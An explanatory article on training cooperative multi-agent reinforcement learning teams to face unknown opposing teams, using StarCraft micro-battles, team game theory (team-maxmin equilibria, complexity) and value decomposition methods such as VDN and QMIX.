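# Training cooperative teams of learning agents to compete against unknown opposing teams

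## What is hard about facing an unknown opposing team?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared world. In some of this work, a team of agents practises acting together and must then beat another team. Each agent sees only part of the situation and has to decide for itself during play, and the opposing team may use tactics that the agents never met in training. Robot football, capture the flag and pursuit by drones are all problems of this kind.

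Most of the evidence, though, comes from small battles in the video game StarCraft II. In one of the simplest, which goes by the name 3m, three marines fight three marines. Leroy, Pisane and Ernst (2022), in *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*, rebuilt this battle so that both sides could learn. A marine has 45 hit points and an attack removes 6 of them, so eight hits kill. The two teams start out of each other's sight. At every step each marine takes one of eight actions: it stands still, moves north, south, east or west, or shoots at one of the three enemies, provided the target is in range. The battle lasts at most 100 steps, and the side with more hit points left at the end wins. (The standard version of 3m stops after 60 steps, according to D4MARL's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*, a guide to these battles.)

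If each marine keeps firing at a different enemy, no enemy dies before the eighth volley, and all three shoot back until then. If the three marines fire at the same enemy, it dies in the third volley, leaving two to shoot back. Players call this focus fire. However, three volleys deliver nine hits when eight are enough, and in a larger team this waste, known as overkill, adds up. To avoid it, a marine has to predict what its teammates are about to shoot at without being able to ask them.

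### Learning from reward

An agent's observation is what it perceives at one step. In 3m, a marine observes its own hit points and position, and the distance, direction and remaining hit points of every other unit in sight. The state is the complete situation, including everything out of sight. After each step the team receives a reward, a single number that all its members share. Leroy and colleagues gave points for damage dealt and for each enemy killed, plus a bonus for killing all of them.

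The agents learn to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Leroy and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a kill 50 steps away counts about 0.6 times as much as a kill now.

An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what the agent has observed so far. The policies of all the agents on a team make up the team policy, and the opposing team's policy is called the opponent strategy.

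Many methods in this field arrive at a policy indirectly, by learning action values. The action value Q(s, u) is the return to expect from taking action u in state s and playing well afterwards. An agent with good estimates of these values only has to take the action with the highest one. Q-learning is the classic way to get the estimates. After acting, the agent compares its old estimate with a better-informed target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action now open to it:

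target = r + γ · max Q(s′, u′)

Here s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions u′ available in it. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target. Say a marine valued a shot at 2.0, received a reward of 0.5 for it, and now estimates its best next action at 3.0. The target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.47, which is higher than 2.0, so the marine raises its estimate for the shot. Over millions of steps, these updates spread the value of winning back to the early moves that made the win possible.

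Q-learning can only correct its estimates for actions the agent has tried. An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best may never discover a better one, so it has to explore during training. Usually, it picks a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Leroy and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1, where every action is random, to 0.05 over two million steps.

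Textbook Q-learning also assumes that the agent knows the state, but a marine sees only part of it, a problem called partial observability. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, which introduced the benchmark that includes 3m, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) gave every unit a sight range of 9 and a shooting range of 6. An agent can't observe units beyond its sight range, and a dead teammate looks exactly like a distant one. Memory helps because an agent that remembers where a unit went can act on more than its current view. Samvelyan and colleagues tested the cooperative method QMIX with and without a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. On a map where two units attack a defensive structure and have to take turns drawing its fire, the median win rate was 100% with memory and 10% without. On another map, where the best plan is to spread out, both versions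 won every time.

### Why most of the evidence comes from StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of such battles, with 22 in the first release. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side. Map names list the units, with m for marine, s for stalker and z for zealot. Marines and stalkers shoot from a distance, while zealots fight at close quarters. In 2s3z, each side has two stalkers and three zealots. In 3s5z, each side has three stalkers and five zealots, and in 10m_vs_11m, ten marines face eleven.

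Before the SMAC benchmark, most papers on cooperative agents used one-off toy problems, which made it hard to compare methods. Samvelyan and colleagues provided common maps, rules for reporting results and free code, which became the field's standard. But SMAC is less useful for studying unknown opponents. Its creators said they chose cooperative tasks partly because these avoid the awkward question of which opponents to evaluate against. The enemy units follow a script, which according to *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight rebuild of the benchmark, is a single order to advance and attack that never changes during the battle.

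Later researchers therefore needed ways to vary the enemy team. Leroy and colleagues let a learning team control the enemy units. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lets users write their own enemy scripts and draw one at random for each battle. Others work in SMAX, a reimplementation that runs much faster because it does not use the StarCraft game engine, and that makes the enemy's behaviour easy to change. All of these grew out of the same benchmark, so their battles look alike and share map names, which helps comparison up to a point. But the enemy in SMAC-Hard differs from the one in SMAC, even on a map with the same name. The evidence is also narrow, since it covers only small groups of units in short fights, with no bases to build or economy to run.

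In *SLICR*, Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested their method on SMAC maps and also on simulated football and a pursuit task in which three predators chase one prey.

### Cooperation and competition together

Two separate problems meet in these battles, and the published numbers make it possible to look at each with the other held still.

Cooperation is hard even when the enemy follows a fixed script. All members of a team receive the same reward, so a marine that wandered off during a won battle gets as much as the two that did the killing. Working out how much each agent contributed is called the credit assignment problem. The number of possible joint moves also makes cooperation difficult. Three marines with eight actions each have 512 combinations per step. In 10m_vs_11m, a living marine can stand still, move in four directions or aim at any of eleven enemies, so ten living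 marines have more than a trillion combinations.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested the simplest approach, in which each agent runs its own Q-learning and treats its teammates as part of the environment. After ten million training steps, its median win rate was 100% with three marines a side, 91% with eight and 16% with twenty-five. QMIX, which uses the full state during training to combine the agents' values, reached 100%, 100% and 72% on the same maps. The scripted opponent played no better on the larger maps and the two sides still had equal numbers, but the agents needed to coordinate more.

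A team trained against one opponent can lose badly to another. Deng and colleagues trained teams against the standard SMAC script, which nearly all current methods beat in almost every battle given enough training, and then matched them against new scripts. On 3m, the easiest map in the set, the four methods they tested won between 1% and 10% of their battles against the new scripts.

Such a drop is possible because the action value, Q, is the expected return after an action, and that return depends on what the enemy does next. The values an agent learns against one opponent are therefore specific to that opponent, even though the formula does not include the opponent. Deng and colleagues give an example from replays of 10m_vs_11m. If the enemy always shoots at the nearest target, a badly wounded marine should fall back so that a healthier teammate becomes the nearest and takes the fire.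 If the enemy always shoots at the weakest target, the wounded marine should step forward and draw the fire while the others attack. The marine's observation may be identical in both cases, but the right action is the opposite.

Partial observability makes this worse because a marine can only work out which rule the enemy follows by watching whom it shoots, and each marine watches from a different position. If one concludes that the enemy attacks the nearest target and another that it attacks the weakest, they will follow incompatible plans, even though each plan is sensible by itself. So teammates need a good response to each opponent, and they also have to settle on the same response at about the same time, usually without being able to communicate.

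### What "unknown" can mean

Papers in this area use "unknown" and "unseen" for very different kinds of opponents, and a result about one kind may transfer poorly to another.

The mildest kind of unknown opponent uses only tactics that came up in training, but in a new combination or in new proportions. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built many such opponents. They described each enemy script by its settings on five strategic axes, which gave 63 strategies, and combined these with different starting distances between the teams to get 189 configurations. In their largest experiment, a team trained on 30 configurations and then faced 10 others. The held-out opponents come from the same grid, so they are mostly new combinations of old settings. Even so, teams trained with QMIX won 58% of their battles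 against configurations from training and 34% against the held-out ones, averaged over all maps and experiment sizes.

A new tactic is harder for the team to face, because the opponent does something that no training opponent did. Deng and colleagues, for example, tested their teams against new scripts after training them only against the standard one. It is difficult to define when a tactic counts as new. Rafieioskouei and colleagues call opponents seen if the training and test sets are identical, and unseen if the two sets have no member in common. This definition separates opponents by identity, not by how they play, so two teams that learned by the same method from different random starts count as different opponents even though they may fight almost identically. On the 3m map, their own method, which had trained against a varied set of opponents, had a median win rate of 99% against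 seen opponents and 89% against unseen ones. Deng and colleagues found win rates of only 1% to 10% on the same map. The gap between the two papers comes partly from the training and partly from how much the test opponents differed from the training ones, and the term "unseen" describes neither.

An opponent may also be a stronger learner, a team that has trained for longer or by a better method and may keep improving during the contests. Leroy and colleagues come closest to this case because they matched their teams against other trained teams as well as a script. However, they froze all the teams before the final games, so an opponent could be stronger but could not adapt.

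The hardest opponent is one trained specifically to beat this team. Researchers freeze the finished team and train a new learner against it, rewarding the learner only for winning. The learner can then exploit any regular habit. In a team of three marines, for example, always pulling back a wounded marine works well against many enemies, but an opponent that has practised against the team thousands of times might learn to chase that marine off and fight the remaining two.

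Unknown teammates are a separate research subject from unknown opponents. In *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, for example, Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022) study what happens when the members of a team change in ability or number. Varying the battlefield is also different from varying the opponent. SMACv2, the successor to SMAC, draws unit types and starting positions at random for each battle, as *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, but a script still controls the enemy. A team can therefore become very good at handling unfamiliar line-ups without ever facing a second way of fighting.

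Most experiments test only new mixtures and new tactics. Kim and colleagues state that their opponents react to what the team does by fixed rules, and that opponents that keep learning or search for the best reply are outside their main scope. The one exception is a pursuit experiment in which predators and prey train against each other, and they call that evidence preliminary. A high win rate against held-out scripts therefore does not show how a team would do against an opponent trained to beat it. Experiments probably leave out such opponents largely because they take more compute. The same scripts can be used to test every team, whereas an opponent built to beat one team has to be trained separately for each.

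## How is a contest between two teams modelled?

The usual model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the agent acts, and fixed probabilities determine the next state and the reward. Other players can appear only as part of the environment, so they can never adapt. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used the Markov game, in which several agents act at every step and each has its own reward. Littman studied only the case of two players with opposite goals and did not cover cooperation. Leroy and colleagues replaced each player with a team and let each agent see only part of the state, which gives the two-team Markov game.

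### The parts of the model

With the 3m battle as the example, a two-team Markov game consists of the following.

- A set of states, with s standing for any one of them.
- A set of actions for each agent. All agents on both sides choose at the same moment. One team's choices together form its joint action, written u for one team and v for the other. With 512 joint actions for each team, a single step can go 512 × 512 = 262,144 ways.
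- A transition function P(s′ | s, u, v), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the teams take joint actions u and v in state s. In StarCraft, the game engine does this job.
- An observation function, which gives each agent its own partial view of the state.
- Two rewards per step, one for each team.
- A discount factor γ.

"Markov" here means that the next state depends only on the current state and the two joint actions. Each agent's policy, however, depends on the whole history of what that agent has observed and done. Much of the theory avoids this complication. For instance, the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concentrates on policies in which an agent's action depends only on the current state and the step number. The marines in 3m could not follow such a policy because they never know the full state.

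Leroy and colleagues also require the game to be symmetric, with the same units and actions on both sides. One team policy can then control either side, so a team can practise against a copy of itself. The 10m_vs_11m map doesn't allow this directly, because one side has eleven targets to choose from and the other has ten. Even when the units are equal, starting positions can favour one side. Li, Zhang and colleagues built SC2BA, a platform on which learning algorithms control both sides of a StarCraft battle, and described it in *StarCraft+* (2025). From watching many battles, they concluded that three soldiers who start in a vertical line facing the enemy win more often than three in a horizontal line. They therefore place the two teams as mirror images and give both the same view of the map.

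### The best team policy depends on the other team

Write π for our team policy and σ for the opponent strategy. Our team's goal is

π* = the π that maximises E[return | π, σ]

The expression must include σ because a team policy is best only against a particular opponent strategy. Such a policy is called a best response. Littman notes that every Markov decision process, which has a single agent, has at least one policy that no other policy outperforms from any state. Many Markov games have no such policy, because a policy that does well against one opponent may do badly against another.

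If the opposing team never changes its strategy, however, the problem becomes simpler. Suppose for the moment that its joint action depends only on the state. We can then average over what it might do:

P_σ(s′ | s, u) = Σ_v σ(v | s) · P(s′ | s, u, v)

The opponent no longer appears on the left-hand side of the equation. If an enemy marine shoots at our nearest unit 70% of the time and at another one otherwise, our team faces a 70% chance of damage in one place and a 30% chance in the other, as if the terrain caused it. The problem now has a single team with a shared reward and partial views, in an environment that does not learn. This is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. QMIX and similar cooperative methods are designed for this kind of problem, so they can train a team against a scripted opponent without modification.

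Real opposing agents act on their own histories rather than on the state. The reduction still works if we count their memories as part of the state, which causes no problem in principle because our agents never see the full state anyway. The reduction fails when the opposing team learns, because P_σ changes whenever σ does, and the action values our team has learned were for the earlier P_σ.

Kim and colleagues define an intermediate case, the exogenous Dec-POMDP. Before each battle, the environment draws a type y, which stands for an opponent strategy and a set of starting conditions, and keeps it until the battle ends. The agents are not told what y is. Each type has its own transition function, reward function and starting positions, while the states, actions, observations and discount factor are the same for all types. Training maximises the average return over the types in the training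 set.

"Exogenous" means that the team cannot influence which type of opponent it gets. It can still influence what the opponent does during the battle, because the scripts react to the state. To use this, Kim and colleagues split the state into a part that the team's current action changes directly, such as the positions of its own marines, and a part that changes mainly through the opponent's actions. For example, a marine that moves forward changes its own position at the next time step, which may change the enemy's target one time step later. The split is only approximate in their simulated battles, because units bump into each other and several things can happen within one time step.

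### Average, worst case and one plan per opponent

Once there are several possible opponents, "the best team policy" can mean at least three things. An invented example makes the differences easy to compute. Suppose there are two opponent strategies: one always shoots the nearest unit and the other always shoots the weakest. Our team has three plans. Plan A wins with probability 0.9 against opponents that shoot the nearest unit and 0.3 against those that shoot the weakest. Plan B does the reverse. Plan C is cautious and wins half the time against both. (A later section reports how much these two targeting rules matter in real battles.)

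| | Shoots nearest | Shoots weakest | 50/50 mix | 80/20 mix | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.3 |
| Plan B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| Plan C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right plan for each opponent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the 80/20 mix, 80% of opponents shoot the nearest unit, so plan A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 of its battles.

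One goal is to maximise the average win rate over a given mix of opponents:

maximise over π: E_σ[ win rate of π against σ ]

Kim and colleagues train for an average of this kind, with the return in place of the win rate. Which plan is best depends on the mix. With the 80/20 mix, plan A is clearly best, and with the proportions reversed, plan B would be. Plan C is never best by this standard, because whatever the mix, either A or B has an average win rate of at least 0.6. An average is therefore meaningful only together with the mix behind it, which researchers choose in most experiments.

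Littman's goal is to do as well as possible against the worst opponent:

maximise over π: min_σ [ win rate of π against σ ]

Now plan C ranks above A and B. This goal suits a team that does not know how likely each opponent is, or that expects opponents to study it and pick whatever hurts it most. However, the team wins less often against weaker opponents. Under the 80/20 mix, plan C's win rate is 0.28 lower than plan A's.

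The remaining goal is to find a good response to each opponent:

for each σ, maximise over π: win rate of π against σ

A team that knows its opponent gets 0.9 whatever the mix is. Compared with the best average it can get without knowing, this is a gain of 0.3 under the 50/50 mix and 0.12 under 80/20. The gain is smaller under 80/20 because plan A is usually right anyway.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues use a ship and a pirate on a three-by-three grid to illustrate the gap between having a single plan for all opponents and having a plan for each. The ship has to get from the middle of one edge to the middle of the opposite edge without going through the centre, so it must pass on the left or on the right. Neither side sees the other. No fixed route is safe, because the pirate could be waiting on it. But if the pirate has settled on guarding one side, the ship can succeed by taking the other.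 In their training problem, the ship's strategy can depend on the pirate's. They score the rule that maps opponent strategies to responses by its probability of success when the opponent's strategy is drawn at random.

A real team is not told which opponent it faces. But a team policy depends on what its agents have observed, so "watch whom the enemy shoots for ten steps, then switch to A or B" is itself a single team policy. Its win rate would be somewhat below 0.9, since the team spends part of the battle identifying the opponent and may guess wrong. Some methods try to get close to 0.9 by inferring the opponent type during play.

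### Why the worst case calls for random play

Littman tested the difference between these goals in a small football game. Two players move on a four-by-five grid, and a player with the ball who tries to move into the other's square loses it to them. Littman trained some players with ordinary Q-learning and others with a variant called minimax-Q. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action, while minimax-Q's uses the highest value that the player can guarantee in the next state whatever the opponent does there. The player can choose its actions at random to get this guarantee, and the algorithm solves a small optimisation problem to find the best probabilities.

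A Q-learning player trained against random moves won 99.4% of its games against a random player and 26.1% against a hand-written one. Another, trained against a second Q-learner, won 99.5% and 76.3%. Littman then froze each player and trained a challenger to beat it, and both Q-learners lost every game to their challengers. The two minimax-Q players won 48.1% and 53.7% of their games against the hand-written player, and 35.0% and 37.5% against their challengers. A perfect worst-case player should break even in a fair game, and Littman attributed minimax-Q's shortfall to too little training.

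The Q-learners did so badly because they always choose the action with the highest value, which makes them predictable. In this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence, just as a player who always chooses rock loses to paper. Value-based methods for teams also pick the highest-valued action during play, so they may have the same weakness. Littman's result comes from one-against-one games on twenty squares, though, so it does not show how serious the weakness is in larger battles.

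In the invented example, choosing a plan at random also helps. Suppose the team flips a fair coin before each battle and plays A on heads and B on tails. Its probability of winning is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 against an opponent that shoots the nearest unit, and also 0.6 against one that shoots the weakest. This guarantee of 0.6 is better than plan C's 0.5, and it holds even if the opponent knows about the coin, as long as it doesn't know how the coin landed. Flipping a coin doesn't help against a known mix of opponents. If 80% shoot the nearest unit and 20% shoot the weakest, the team wins with probability 0.6 by flipping the coin and 0.78 by always playing A.

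### Teammates need to share the coin

A single player can always flip a coin, but a team has a further problem. Suppose that the team has two agents, and that they win only 0.2 of their battles, against either opponent, if they follow different plans. If each flips its own fair coin, both play A a quarter of the time, both play B a quarter of the time, and they mismatch half the time. Against an opponent that shoots the nearest unit, they win

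0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

and the same against the other opponent. So the guarantee falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Biased coins don't help, because an opponent can take advantage of the bias. A team whose members can't share a coin does better to play the cautious plan C, which guarantees 0.5.

Von Stengel and Koller introduced the general version of this idea in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997), for a team with a common goal facing a single adversary. The teammates may agree beforehand on how likely each is to take each action, but they must make their random choices separately. The team-maxmin equilibrium is the set of strategies that gives the team the highest guaranteed result. In the invented example, that is plan C for both agents.

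The team-maxmin equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016), Basilico, Celli and colleagues describe it as the best Nash equilibrium for the team. Others can be much worse. Suppose both agents in the example play B and the opponent always shoots the nearest unit, which gives the team a win rate of 0.3. If either agent switches to A on its own, the plans no longer match and the win rate drops to 0.2, so neither has a reason to switch, even though switching together would raise it to 0.9. The opponent has no reason to change either. Basilico and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how many times worse than the team-maxmin equilibrium another Nash equilibrium can be, even with two teammates who have two actions each.

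They also measured how much a team gains when its members can correlate their choices, for example by using a shared coin. Such a team behaves like a single player whose actions are joint actions. The price of uncorrelation is the team's guaranteed value with correlation divided by its guaranteed value without it. In the invented example, this is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. They proved that this ratio cannot exceed m^(n−2), where m is the number of actions per player and n is the number of players including the adversary, and that some games reach this limit. With three teammates, one adversary and eight actions per player, the limit is 64.

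*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) gives a simple game that reaches this bound. An opponent secretly places a penny heads or tails up, then two teammates each do the same, and the team wins one point if all three match. The team can guarantee an average of 1/4 point if the teammates choose sides by flipping separate coins, and 1/2 if they both follow one shared flip. The formula gives this same factor of two for two actions and three players.

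The same game shows that the order of commitment matters. If the opponent has to fix its probabilities first, its safest choice is 50/50, and the teammates can win half the time without a shared coin by both always playing heads. If the team commits first and has no shared coin, it wins only a quarter of the time. The minimax theorem guarantees that this order makes no difference in games between two individual players with opposite interests, but this guarantee does not hold for a team without shared randomness.

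Teammates can share a coin without communicating during play. In Farina's example, a team writes its plans on cards, seals them in envelopes, and picks one envelope just before the game. The teammates could also feed the time on a common clock into the same random number generator. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) formalizes the idea for Markov games with one random signal, drawn for the whole episode, that every player's choices can depend on. A team of learning agents could do this by storing the same random seed in each agent before a battle.

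Partial observability adds another kind of loss, which a shared coin can't repair. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compares teams that can't correlate at all, teams that agree on a random plan before play, and teams that can also talk during play. Each of these can guarantee at least as much as the one before. In one example, a "spy" on the team sees which of m actions the opponent has taken but can only report it. If the spy can talk, its teammates copy the opponent's action and always win, but otherwise they win one time in m. A marine that notices whom the enemy is shooting but can't tell its teammates is in a similar position. However, when Celli and Gatti solved randomly generated games, the loss from not communicating was extremely small, so cases like the spy's may be unusual.

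### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

A computer can efficiently find an equilibrium in a one-shot game between two individual players with opposite interests. Finding one is harder for teams, and how much harder depends on how many players the other side has.

The strongest positive result is for a team facing a single adversary. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in such a Markov game. In each round, every team member adjusts its own policy slightly in the direction that improves the team's result, and the adversary then plays its best response. After many rounds, a final calculation finds an equilibrium policy for the adversary. The running time grows with the sum of the players' action counts rather than their product. For a team of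 three marines with eight actions each, the sum is 24 and the product is 512. But the algorithm assumes that every player sees the whole state, and it may end in an equilibrium that is poor for the team, such as the one where both agents play B. Finding the team-maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

When both sides are teams, as in 3m, finding even one Nash equilibrium is hard. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the problem is PPAD-complete when each team has two or more players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. It also includes finding equilibria in games without teams, so having only two opposing interests does not make the problem easier. The result covers approximate equilibria if the required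 precision increases with the size of the game. It is not known whether finding an equilibrium to a fixed precision, such as within five percentage points, is also hard. Anagnostides and colleagues think their result explains an earlier finding that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge even in two-against-two games.

Limited information alone can make a game hard. A team whose members each see different things and can't talk is mathematically like one player who keeps forgetting. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) restates a result that finding the best strategy for such a player is NP-hard, even approximately and with no opponent. These results all concern the hardest games of each kind, so they don't prove that a particular battle such as 3m is hard. They do help explain why methods like QMIX are built to find a good response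 to whatever opponents the team meets in training, rather than an equilibrium.

### Training rewards often don't cancel out

The results on equilibria assume a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. A battle scored +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw is an example. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, adding a constant to one side's reward at each step typically leaves the equilibria unchanged, so it is enough that the two rewards always add up to the same number, even if that number isn't zero.

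Learning from wins and losses alone is slow, because two untrained teams in 3m may wander around for the whole battle without meeting. Researchers therefore use shaped rewards, which also give points for useful intermediate steps. In competitive SMAC, the version by Leroy and colleagues, a team earns points for damage, kills and victory, and never loses any. Both teams get nothing if they avoid each other and many points if they both fight hard, so their rewards don't add up to a constant and the game is not zero-sum.

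This means a team can earn more reward for a loss than for a win. Suppose that in 3m a team deals 60 points of damage, takes 72, and nobody dies before time runs out. The team loses because it has fewer hit points left. In another battle it deals 18 points, takes none, and wins. If the reward is proportional to damage dealt, the team earns more than three times as much for the loss. This doesn't happen when one team destroys the other, because the bonuses for kills and victory then favour the winner. But in general a team learns to protect its own marines only because a living marine can do more damage later.

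Shaped rewards also change how a learning opponent behaves. In a zero-sum game, an opponent that tries to maximise its own reward is also trying to minimise ours. With the rewards of competitive SMAC, it tries only to deal damage, and it may accept heavy losses in an exchange that also benefits us. Training against it therefore differs from training against an opponent that tries to beat us.

In SC2BA, Li and colleagues kept the points for damage and kills and added penalties for the damage a team takes and for its own deaths. They also penalized losing and drawing, and they penalized both teams when time runs out with units alive on both sides. This was meant to push teams into fighting, since a team penalized for losing might otherwise avoid contact. Penalizing a team for its own damage and deaths brings its reward closer to the result of the battle, but the game still isn't zero-sum, because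 both teams are penalized for a draw.

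## How do value-based methods train a team?

Against a scripted opponent, the three marines in 3m face a Dec-POMDP. The simplest approach, training the whole team as a single Q-learner that estimates a value for each of the 512 joint actions, is impractical for larger teams because they have far too many joint actions. The marines also couldn't use the learned values in play, because picking the best joint action requires a controller that sees the whole state and controls every marine.

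A central learner can go wrong even with two agents. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in small mazes and found that a central learner tended to end up with one agent working and the other idle, which they call the lazy agent problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's exploration mostly gets in the way and lowers the shared reward.

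Training happens in a simulator, so the learning algorithm can use the full state even if the agents can't observe it. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses this extra information during training, but it has to produce agents that need only their own observations in play.

### Independent Q-learning and its moving target

The simplest method, independent Q-learning, uses no central information. Each agent learns values only for its own actions, so three marines have just 24 values to estimate at each step.

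A small game from Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows the weakness. Two agents each choose A or B once. The team gets 8 points if both choose B, 1 point if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Early in training, agent 2 picks at random, so action B is worth (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 to agent 1 on average. Later, agent 2 has learned to pick B and picks at random only 5% of the time, so it picks B with probability 0.975. Action B is now worth 0.975 × 8 + 0.025 × 1, or about 7.8, to agent 1. The value agent 1 is trying to learn has changed because its teammate's behavior changed, even though the rules of the game are the same.

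In a battle, this happens to all three marines at once, in every situation they meet. In ordinary Q-learning, the values are guaranteed to converge if the agent explores enough and the environment stays the same. Rashid and colleagues point out that independent Q-learning has no such guarantee, even with unlimited exploration. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues add in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when agents learn at the same time, their value estimates become unstable and their updates noisy, which can prevent them from coordinating.

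Shared rewards also mislead independent learners. A marine that wanders off while its teammates make a kill still gets the reward, so it learns to value wandering off more highly. Sunehag and colleagues call such rewards spurious. An agent can also undervalue a good shot because a teammate's exploration led to a bad result. Hysteretic Q-learning reduces this second error by making agents lower their estimates more slowly than they raise them. Even so, independent Q-learning works surprisingly well, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

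### The IGM condition

A better method would learn the value of the whole team's action, which doesn't mistake a teammate's choice for luck, and still give each agent a score that it can maximise alone. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the requirement that links the two the Individual-Global-Max (IGM) condition. Write τᵢ for everything agent i has observed and done so far, Qᵢ(τᵢ, uᵢ) for its utility, and Q_tot(τ, u) for the joint value, where τ and u collect the histories and actions of all n agents. The condition is

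argmax Q_tot(τ, u) = ( argmax Q₁(τ₁, u₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ) )

where argmax means "the action with the highest value". So if each agent picks the action with its own highest utility, the team ends up with the joint action that has the highest joint value.

The condition only constrains which action scores highest. A utility is a score for ranking one agent's actions. It doesn't have to estimate a return, and in the methods below it generally doesn't.

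IGM also reduces the computation needed for training. The Q-learning target contains the value of the best next action, which for a team is the best next joint action. If IGM holds, the algorithm can find it by choosing each agent's highest-utility action separately. In 10m_vs_11m, that means comparing 10 × 16 = 160 utilities instead of a trillion joint values.

### VDN: adding the utilities up

Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues proposed, define the joint value as a sum:

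Q_tot(τ, u) = Q₁(τ₁, u₁) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ)

A sum satisfies IGM because each agent controls exactly one term, and the sum is largest when every term is.

Suppose the three marines' utilities for their chosen actions are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, so the joint value is 3.0, and the target is 3.6. The joint value is 0.6 too low, so the update raises all three utilities a little. One update doesn't show which marine deserved the credit, which becomes clear only over many battles. If the team does equally well whether a marine stands still or moves north, that marine's utilities for those two actions become similar, while its utility for an action that regularly precedes kills becomes higher.

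The weakness of a sum is that one agent's contribution can't depend on what the others do. Take the two-action game again, where the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 8. If changing one agent from A to B adds 1 point, a sum forces the second agent's change to add 1 point as well, which gives 2 for the pair (B, B) when the true reward is 8. VDN can only look for the closest compromise. With all four joint actions equally common, the best-fitting sum gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. Rashid and colleagues trained both VDN and their own method, QMIX, on this game, and VDN's values came out close to that calculation:

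| Joint action | Reward | VDN's value | QMIX's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN still ranks (B, B) highest, so both agents make the right choice in this game. But Q-learning uses these values to evaluate earlier decisions, where the error can lead to a wrong choice. Rashid and colleagues added an earlier step in which agent 1 alone decides whether the team plays this game next or one that gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. VDN valued the first option at about 6.4 and the second at about 6.9, so the team chose the second and got 7. QMIX valued them at 7.9 and 6.9, so the team chose the first and got 8.

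### QMIX: mixing the utilities

A sum is more than IGM needs. It is enough that raising any agent's utility never lowers the joint value, a property called monotonicity:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

If the agents start from any joint action and switch one at a time to the action with their own highest utility, each switch raises that agent's utility or leaves it unchanged, so the joint value can't fall. Because this holds for every starting joint action, none has a higher joint value than the combination of the agents' separate best choices.

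QMIX therefore replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which takes in the utilities of the chosen actions and outputs the joint value. QMIX takes the absolute values of the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, so that none are negative. The network is monotonic because it multiplies only by non-negative numbers and applies increasing functions. The constants it adds, called biases, can have either sign.

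The two-action game shows how this fixes VDN's problem. Suppose both agents have utility 0 for A and 1 for B, and let x be the sum of the two chosen utilities. The following is a tiny mixing network:

Q_tot = x + 6 · max(0, x − 1)

If both agents choose A, x is 0 and the joint value is 0. If one chooses B, x is 1 and the joint value is 1. If both do, x is 2 and the joint value is 2 + 6 × 1 = 8. These are exactly the right values, and the only negative number in the formula is the −1, which is a bias. Now let each agent choose alone. Agent 1 compares 0 with 1 and picks B, and so does agent 2. Together they have found the best joint action, although neither knows the other's utilities or the mixing formula. (The real network has more units and uses a smoother function than max.)

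The same formula changes how the agents share credit. When both play A, a small increase in agent 1's utility raises the joint value by the same amount. When both play B, it raises the joint value by seven times as much, so an error in the joint value leads to a correspondingly larger correction to each agent's utility.

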